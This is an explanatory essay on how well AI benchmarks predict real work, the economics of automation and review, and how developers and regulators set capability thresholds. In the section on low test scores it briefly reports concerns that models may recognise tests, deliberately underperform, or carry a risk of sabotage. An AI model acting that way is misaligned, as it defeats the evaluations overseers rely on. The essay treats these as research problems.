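The choice of work explains much of this gap. Language models are good at producing text and tables, while many of the freelance projects require a system to operate specialised software and notice visual errors, such as a chair drawn without back legs. The freelance projects are also longer, and one corrupted file or missing scene can make an otherwise good delivery unacceptable. GDPval gives the model a self-contained request with the necessary documents attached, so someone has already worked out what the client needs.

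Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI could take over. A company that used a model with a 48% score on GDPval would still have to find out which half of the model's work was worse than an expert's, and some of the failures could be serious. The freelance index gives no credit for a draft that would save a designer two days. Its top score of 2.5% also comes from only six successful projects, so one more would have raised it to 2.9%.

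Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises GDPval as meticulous and realistic, and estimates that the benchmark cost millions of dollars, but considers complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. That criticism seems too strong if it means that such tests are uninformative, since a model that can't write an acceptable legal brief is unlikely to replace a lawyer. But the criticism is right that even a perfect score wouldn't cover the work lawyers do between briefs.

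### Experiments with working programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR tested AI's effect on real work in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each one. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

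That result is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well, and METR's follow-up with later tools suggested that AI saved time. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR believes that the true effect was larger and that more recent models speed programmers up materially.

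METR distrusts its own figures because AI tools had become so popular that some programmers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once. A programmer who could do each of three tasks in an hour might give all three to agents and have them finished after two hours. Each task would take twice as long, so a trial that timed each task separately would record a slowdown, even though the programmer had done three hours' work in two.

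The 2025 trial showed that people's own estimates of how much time they save are unreliable. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not necessarily make a whole company faster.

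### Patches that pass and patches that people want

SWE-bench checks whether a patch works, but maintainers also have to work with the code after they merge it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others ignored the project's standards.

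The reviewers also rejected about a third of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness in its estimate of a half. The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, were also at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism. The study is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates the share of issues an agent can resolve without further work, but it doesn't show that the agents would still have failed after a round of comments.

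Records of what programmers produce are less open to this problem, and they show large increases. A study of 802 developers by He and co-authors found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. But a pull request is only a proposal to change code, and three small ones may be worth less than one large one.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly. If the two percentages applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 / 1.3). The releases might be bigger and better, or much of the extra code might be wasted or waiting for review. Steps that AI has not sped up can hold back the final product even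 when code is written much faster.

### Open-ended research

Research needs judgement at more points than programming does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

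Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. The difference between the agents' engineering and their research is more informative. These agents would have scored well on a benchmark that graded only whether the experiments ran, but the score would not have reflected why the authors turned them down.

### Naam's argument from company data

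AI developers have records of thousands of real tasks, and Google and OpenAI have published some of theirs. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He calculates time horizons like METR's for work inside the two companies and finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

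For comparison, he extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizons that METR's method would give for current models. The estimates are about nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure, and about six hours, or 41 times the Google figure. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of rapid progress, is more than 100 times too high. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either projection.

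OpenAI's posts support the first part of this better than the second. They give success rates in the text for two lengths of task, and no 80% horizon. The last two rows of this table are rough estimates from fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, with the middle of each range (on a logarithmic scale) as the task length:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
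| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October agrees with Naam's, although he raised his to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. It also grew slowly, as he says. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's. Someone who looked at the 50% row would conclude that real work was following the benchmark trend from a lower starting point.

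The 80% row is also much less reliable, because it extends the curve down to tasks far shorter than the ones it was based on. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only five minutes. Naam worked from OpenAI's charts, which cover more task lengths, so his estimate should be better than this one. Still, four months of data on a quantity this sensitive is weak evidence for a claim about long-run growth. Google published figures for a single period, which can't show growth.

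### How comparable the numbers are

In its September post, OpenAI says an AI classifier read the agents' sessions, judged whether each had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI did not time anyone doing the tasks, and it left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. METR's grader tests the finished work, while a classifier that reads a session may accept work with a hidden mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed assignments can need substantial correction, which would make the true success rates lower still.

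Human help also complicates the comparison. In the September data, a researcher intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, which is closer to METR's conditions.

Different definitions of "human time" could account for most of Naam's gap. METR times people who are new to each task, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's experienced researchers would take, a tenfold correction reduces the 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold and correctly replies that his gaps are larger, but the remaining threefold gap is a delay of perhaps seven months at METR's recent pace.

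The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In the November post, OpenAI put success at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers divided their requests equally between monitoring and serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents and made four-fifths of their requests about serving code, it would fall to 36% with no change in the agents. OpenAI saw researchers delegate higher-level and longer tasks over the year, so its success rates may understate how much the agents improved. They may also overstate how well agents would do across all research work, since people tend not to delegate tasks they expect the agents to fail.

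METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers critics only a weak reply to Naam's argument. METR concluded that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, but it relied largely on an index of well-specified tests and warned, as Infobae reports, that the index may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found the report "missing too much".

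Naam has good reason to say that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can be left alone with several hours of a researcher's work. His claim that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest needs a better test. OpenAI could draw a random sample of the tasks its researchers face, including those they would not normally delegate, time some of the researchers doing them, and keep the sample for testing later models. Researchers who did not know whether a person or an agent had done the work could then decide whether to accept it.

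## When gradual progress changes effects sharply

Agents' success rates on real work have risen fairly steadily, but steady improvement can still have sudden effects, as when a company stops checking an AI system's refunds. Since 2022, researchers have argued about the narrower question of whether benchmark scores themselves jump.

### Jumps in benchmark scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3's scores were close to zero for versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design was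 the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with 540 billion parameters and no major redesign. Extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these results.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring method might create these jumps, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a ten-digit answer unless all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% accuracy per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Accuracy per digit can therefore rise smoothly while the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

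Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks, they found that small models gave the correct answer a higher probability as they grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But scores also jumped on tests that ask for a single choice, which have no long answer to get partly right.

Later work suggests that all-or-nothing scoring explains some sudden jumps in performance but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, scoring them by the probability they gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. Performance still stayed flat until a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level, and only then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks on which scores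 jumped even with partial credit, including one on phonetic transcription.

Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the remaining jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its example, a sharp improvement at adding large numbers, came from prompting models to work step by step rather than from making them larger. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score attainable with a given training budget. Their estimates from older models still fit newer ones well on four of six benchmarks, but the best attainable score in mathematics kept rising.

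### Long chains of steps

Schaeffer's argument is about what we can infer about a model from its score, and it doesn't make the effects of using the model any more gradual. If a bank transfer goes to an account number with one wrong digit, the customer gains nothing from the other digits being right. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives similar examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe.

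Take a job in which one mistake at any step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes them 90% of the time:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length of job it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
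| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one point, although the agent becomes useful for jobs ten times as long.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its reliability from 99% to 99.9%. In METR's data, success rates also decline more gently as tasks get longer than the chain model predicts. If Claude Opus 4.6 had faced a constant risk of failure per minute, its 12-hour horizon at 50% would have implied a 3.9-hour horizon at 80%, but METR's estimate was about 70 minutes. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

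*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies how a firm would respond as AI becomes more reliable. In the paper's model, an AI system can do several steps in a row while a person checks only the final output. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often, and each failure requires another attempt and another check.

One of their examples has two steps. The first takes a person 6 minutes (the unit is arbitrary) and is hard for AI, and the second takes 8 minutes and is easy. Prompting the AI and checking its final output takes 4 minutes per attempt. If the AI's quality is *α*, it succeeds at the easy step with probability *α* and at the hard one with probability *α*^11. The cheapest arrangement depends on *α*:

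- Below 0.5, the person does both steps, which takes 14 minutes.
- From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and the expected time is 6 + 4/*α* minutes.
- Above about 0.92, the AI does both steps with one check at the end, and the expected time is 4/*α*^12 minutes.

Raising *α* from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves more than six minutes. At 0.92, the hard step passes from the person to the AI all at once. The total time does not jump there, but each further improvement in *α* saves over 25 times as much time as an equal improvement just below 0.92.

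In another example, the firm gives the AI a step it completes only 30% of the time, because one check can then cover three steps. A test of that step alone would suggest leaving it to a person. Demirer and colleagues found that the steps AI performs in real workflows tend to be next to each other, as the model predicts. But they compared different workflows, which doesn't show whether firms reorganise suddenly.

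### When people stop checking

People have a reason to stop reviewing an AI system's output once the expected cost of skipping a check falls below the cost of the check. Suppose a system handles refunds. Checking a refund costs $1 and catches every mistake, and an unchecked mistake costs the company $50. Skipping a check costs an average of $50 times the error rate, so checking saves money only when the error rate is above 2%.

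The company checks all 1,000 daily refunds when the error rate is 2.1% and none when it falls to 1.9%. This small improvement eliminates the reviewers' work but barely changes the company's total costs, because it now loses about $950 a day to mistakes instead of spending $1,000 on checks. Customers are worse off even though the system has improved, because the number of mistakes that reach them rises from zero to 19 a day.

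The break-even point depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch and who bears the cost of the rest. If reviewers catch only 80% of mistakes, checking is worth less, and the company should stop checking when the error rate falls to 2.5%. If customers bear $40 of the $50 cost of a mistake and the company counts only its own $10, it will stop at 10%, when the system is still making 100 mistakes a day. A regulator who wanted checks to continue for longer could make the company pay for the mistakes.

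### The work that remains

Suppose AI makes 90% of a job instant and a person still has to do the other 10%. The person can now do ten jobs in the time that one used to take. If AI makes a share *s* of the work instant, then:

highest possible output = 1 / (1 − *s*) times the original

When AI automates part of a job, the work left to people limits how much faster the whole job can get. Raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 60% raises the maximum speedup from 2 times to 2.5 times, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 times to 100 times. The last few percentage points therefore matter far more than the early ones, even if AI takes over the work at a constant pace.

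Actual gains will usually be smaller than tenfold. If AI does the 90% ten times as fast as a person instead of instantly, and the person has to wait for it, output rises 5.3-fold. If the AI is instant but reviewing its work takes a tenth of the time the whole job used to take, output rises fivefold. And if customers don't want ten times the output, it is worth less than ten times as much. But the tenfold limit assumes that the job needs its parts in fixed proportions. A researcher who can run unlimited experiments may need fewer clever ideas, and could then exceed the limit.

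*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why the early gains can be small. Doing one task often keeps a worker good at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Once machines can do the rest of the related tasks too, workers no longer need the practice, and the firm can automate all of them.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks complements when more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this idea to the whole American economy. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. When *σ* is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. When *σ* is below one, every task is a "weak link", so total output stays finite even if the output of all other tasks is unlimited.

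Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changes. Then:

output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)) times the original

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of *σ*. The last two rows of this table extend their formula to larger shares:

| Tasks automated | Share of costs | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
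| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Nine-tenths of everything | 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times |
| Nearly everything | 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |

The right-hand column matches the limits for a single job only by coincidence. The worker in that example spends all the time saved on the remaining tenth of the work, whereas this formula does not move any workers to other tasks. Output would rise further if the displaced workers took up the remaining tasks, so these figures are too low as long-run forecasts.

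Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run, in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the two groups' disagreement to how seriously they take weak links.

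The simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the resulting automation rates are halved, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their general argument about bottlenecks is much stronger than their evidence for any date in the simulations.

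Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that when machines take over some tasks, workers can concentrate on the remaining ones. Suppose a worker splits the day equally between two tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the quality of the product is the two multiplied together, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task with a quality of 0.3, the worker can spend all day on the other and raise its quality to 1. The product's quality rises to 0.3, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. In their full model, firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can also rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

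Weak links may not delay harm the way they delay economic gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can damage a whole chain. An AI system that is superhuman only at software might add little to national output but still help someone hack the financial system. The attacker's own plan may also have weak links, so a dangerous ability won't necessarily have a sudden effect.

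### Why many jumps blur

The refund company switches abruptly because it has a single break-even point, but other firms have different ones. If a check costs $1 and the cost of a mistake ranges from $5 to $50,000, the break-even error rates range from 20% down to 0.002%. Suppose firms are distributed evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, and the error rate halves every six months. About 7.5% of the firms will then stop checking in each six-month period, and the full change will take more than six years. The economy therefore changes gradually even though each firm switches suddenly. A benchmark's average score changes gradually for the same reason when its items vary in difficulty.

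Reorganisation also takes time, because firms have to rewrite procedures, retrain staff and wait for contracts to expire. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to automate its telephone exchanges. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds that even when an economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks slowly in the long run.

This is a good argument against expecting a sudden jump in national output, but it has limits. If a new model made a tenth as many mistakes as its predecessor and every firm switched to it at once, a quarter of the firms in the example would stop checking at the same time. Averaging across firms is also no help when a single organisation matters most. An AI company that automates much of its own research might feel the effects long before the average firm does.

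### Which milestones make useful markers

Forecasters and policymakers would like a milestone that warns them before a large effect arrives. Four questions help to judge a candidate:

1. Can anyone measure it?
2. Will it be visible before the effect?
3. Is there a mechanism that connects it to the effect?
4. Will it mean the same thing after developers train their models to reach it?

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI that compare a system with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. Evaluators could measure these levels by giving many people the same tasks, and they would see a system approaching each level. This would be expensive, though, and developers could train models for the chosen tasks. There is also no mechanism that makes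 a system's effects change sharply at the 90th percentile. A company deciding whether to check the refunds a system issues needs to know the system's error rate, because even the best human clerks may make too many mistakes to go unchecked.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones. With an *automated coder*, a company trying to build AGI could replace all its human coders, use up to 5% of its computing power on the AI, and progress as fast as it would with human coders who had no AI help. A later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, can also automate the rest of the research, including choosing experiments.

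An automated coder, a system able to replace a company's human coders, could have a sharp effect because human coding time would no longer limit the company. The gain might still be modest, because the company would also need computing power and good ideas for experiments. The milestone would remain largely meaningful even if developers trained systems to reach it, since any system that reached it could replace the coders.

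The main problem is measuring when AI can automate coding, since no company is likely to dismiss its coders to test whether AI can replace them. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates METR's time horizons and guesses which horizon an automated coder would need. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. Developers can also train on tasks like METR's, which makes the horizon a weaker proxy for automated coding.

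Milestones that sound similar can also be far apart in time. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. This definition covers choosing research directions as well as coding. According to the newsletter, when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can easily double or triple the forecast time to reach it.

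Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate uplift, meaning how much faster programmers work with AI, if someone ran a good study of it every six months. Uplift is easier to observe than an automated coder and should rise before one arrives. But METR has had trouble recruiting programmers willing to work without AI, so such studies will probably be hard to run.

National output would be a poor early marker. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, output looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep some. Within a company, the share of working time that still needs people would give earlier warning, because the limit on output rises steeply once that share gets small. Managers would have to include time spent supervising and correcting the AI in that share.

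A good marker for deciding when to stop checking is the system's error rate on a fresh random sample of the company's own jobs, compared with the break-even rate. The error rate is measurable, it falls towards the break-even rate before the change, and a model trained to lower it across all such jobs does make fewer mistakes. However, rare errors take many trials to detect. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the refund company needs about 150 jobs in a row without a mistake. A bank that loses $50,000 per mistake and pays $1 per check would need about 150,000 in a row.

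## How developers and governments set capability thresholds

Developers and governments base capability thresholds on things they can measure before harm occurs, such as what a model can do or how much computation its training took. A company can decide when to stop checking refunds by counting mistakes, because it can tolerate a few, but AI-assisted attacks are too harmful to wait for and count.

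### Risk, capability, outcomes and compute

A threshold can refer to a harm, to an ability that could cause it, to an effect that people have begun to see, or to the size of a training run:

| Stated in | Example | What it tracks | How well anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | A model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain harm by more than 1 percentage point | The likelihood and severity of the harm | Badly, because the estimate needs guesses about attackers and defences |
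| Capability | A model can do a certain dangerous task | One cause of the harm | Fairly well, by testing the model |
| Outcomes | The pace of AI progress doubles | An effect already under way | Fairly well, but only once it has begun |
| Compute | Training takes more than 10^25 operations | Very roughly, the model's abilities | Well, even before training starts |

The outcome in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which treats a doubling as one sign that AI has automated AI research. The company would also have to judge whether the doubling came from AI or from extra staff and computing power.

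Regulators in other industries often set risk thresholds, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Engineers in these industries can draw on decades of records, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI.

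*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. The experts generally wanted several kinds of threshold for different decisions. They widely agreed that training compute alone isn't enough to judge a system too risky, but were split on its other uses. They also agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on what would justify a particular one. Only 116 people finished the survey. It included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so it can't show that experts favour them over other approaches.

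### Setting a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated limit on risk refers to what the public cares about, can be the same for very different dangers, and makes it harder for a company to decide after a test that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a company can stay under the limit by producing a low estimate, and nobody yet has a reliable method of estimating these risks.

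Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates would also inform those decisions, and could count for more if they became more reliable. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk thresholds, because the public bears much of the risk.

The procedure might go like this for an invented danger, telephone fraud:

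1. **Harm scenario.** Criminals use a model to run thousands of telephone scams at once and steal over $1 billion in a year. The regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of this by more than 1 percentage point.
2. **Ability.** What the criminals lack today is enough skilled callers who can keep up a deception for weeks. If a model could do this, the regulator's analysts estimate a 20% chance that a gang would use it on that scale and a 25% chance that the banks would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, so this ability needs a threshold.
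3. **Proxy test.** Testers can't defraud real customers, so the model tries to deceive 100 paid volunteers into handing over pretend money.
4. **Trigger score.** The analysts think that a model which deceives half the volunteers could run the real scam. They expect better prompts and tools to add up to 20 percentage points after the test, so they want to catch any model with a true success rate of 30% or more. Such a model would deceive at least 23 of the 100 volunteers about 95% of the time, so they set the trigger at 23.
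5. **Response.** A developer whose model reaches the trigger has to identify its users and monitor their calls well enough to cut the chance of large-scale misuse from 20% to 4%. That brings the risk down to 1%.

The second step is the weakest. If the chance of a gang using the model this way were 4%, the risk would already be within the limit and the threshold would be unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict.

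The safety margin in the fourth step is also hard to justify with numbers. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one, measured in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods). The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be, and it now relies on broader arguments.

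### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model that deceives 60 of the 100 volunteers can clearly deceive people, but if it deceives only five, the testers may not have elicited its full ability. A gang with months to work could write better instructions, connect the model to stolen personal data or train it on recordings of successful scams. The volunteers may also be more suspicious than a customer who isn't expecting fraud.

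In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's capabilities was low. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only seven of twelve companies' policies covered elicitation, the use of such techniques to bring out a model's full capabilities.

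A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model might even do badly on purpose, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists as a subject for further research.

A threshold policy can require safeguards unless the developer can rule out the capability. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the company's highest cyber capability level, and gave that as its reason for making the announcement. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published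 a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Requiring safeguards whenever developers cannot rule out a dangerous ability is sensible when a mistake would be very harmful, but this rule becomes less informative as models improve. If developers can never rule the ability out, every new model triggers the safeguards, and the threshold no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

### What to do after an imperfect test

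Suppose that before testing a model, experts estimate a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability. A model "passes" the test if it succeeds at the dangerous tasks. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of models with the ability pass, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 95% of models without it fail.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 that lack it, 45 pass by mistake. So 135 models pass, and 90 of them, or 67%, have the ability. The other 865 fail, and 10 of them, or about 1.2%, have the ability.

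Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent all of the $200 million in harm that a model with the ability would cause if released without them. A model that failed the test still has a 1.2% chance of having the ability, so the expected harm from releasing it without safeguards is more than $2 million. That exceeds the cost of the safeguards, so the developer should keep them even though the model failed.

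The break-even probability is 0.5%. With a starting estimate of 10%, failing the test lowers the probability that a model has the ability below 0.5% only if the test's sensitivity is at least 95.7%. If poor elicitation has reduced the sensitivity to 60%, a model that fails still has a 4.5% chance of having the ability, and the expected harm is nearly $9 million.

In this example the developer should pay for the safeguards whatever the test result, but the result affects how much more protection is worth buying. Safeguards that prevented the harm would be worth up to $20 million before the test, $133 million after a pass, and $2.3 million after a fail.

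A second failed test would reduce the chance to about 0.12%, which is low enough to drop the safeguards. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. If the same testers use the same weak harness twice, they will probably miss the same models both times.

The result also depends on how likely the ability is to lead to harm. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that someone would use it successfully, the expected harm after a failed test would be about $230,000, and the $1 million safeguards would not be worth their cost.

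### How three companies' policies work

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all combine descriptions of dangerous abilities with required responses, but they differ in how firmly they commit the company:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
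| Levels | Four separate thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical |
| Trigger | Abilities such as helping people with basic training make weapons, or heavy reliance on AI systems that could carry out sabotage | High: could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: could create unprecedented new ones | Tracked: the risk becomes significant. Critical: the threat needs the strictest controls |
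| Response | Company safeguards, and a published account of the risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Tracked: proportionate assessment and safeguards. Critical: the strictest ones |

Anthropic changed its policy the most in 2026. Until February it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". For future levels, it also replaced fixed lists of controls with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low.

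The policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet show that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Neither commitment applies if some competitors are close behind and careless about safety, though Anthropic says it may pause anyway.

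OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capability areas, including biology and chemistry. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. There, OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

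Google DeepMind (2025) had already tightened the definitions of its Critical levels to pick out the most serious threats. In April 2026 it added the Tracked levels, which call for earlier action. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, to protect models against insiders and well-funded criminal groups as well as ordinary hackers. A lower level works like the safety margin in the fraud example, but it helps only if the developer tests often enough to catch a model after it reaches the lower level and before it reaches the higher one.

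### Triggers in law

Legislators have mostly avoided writing capability thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it over the threshold but would hardly change its abilities.

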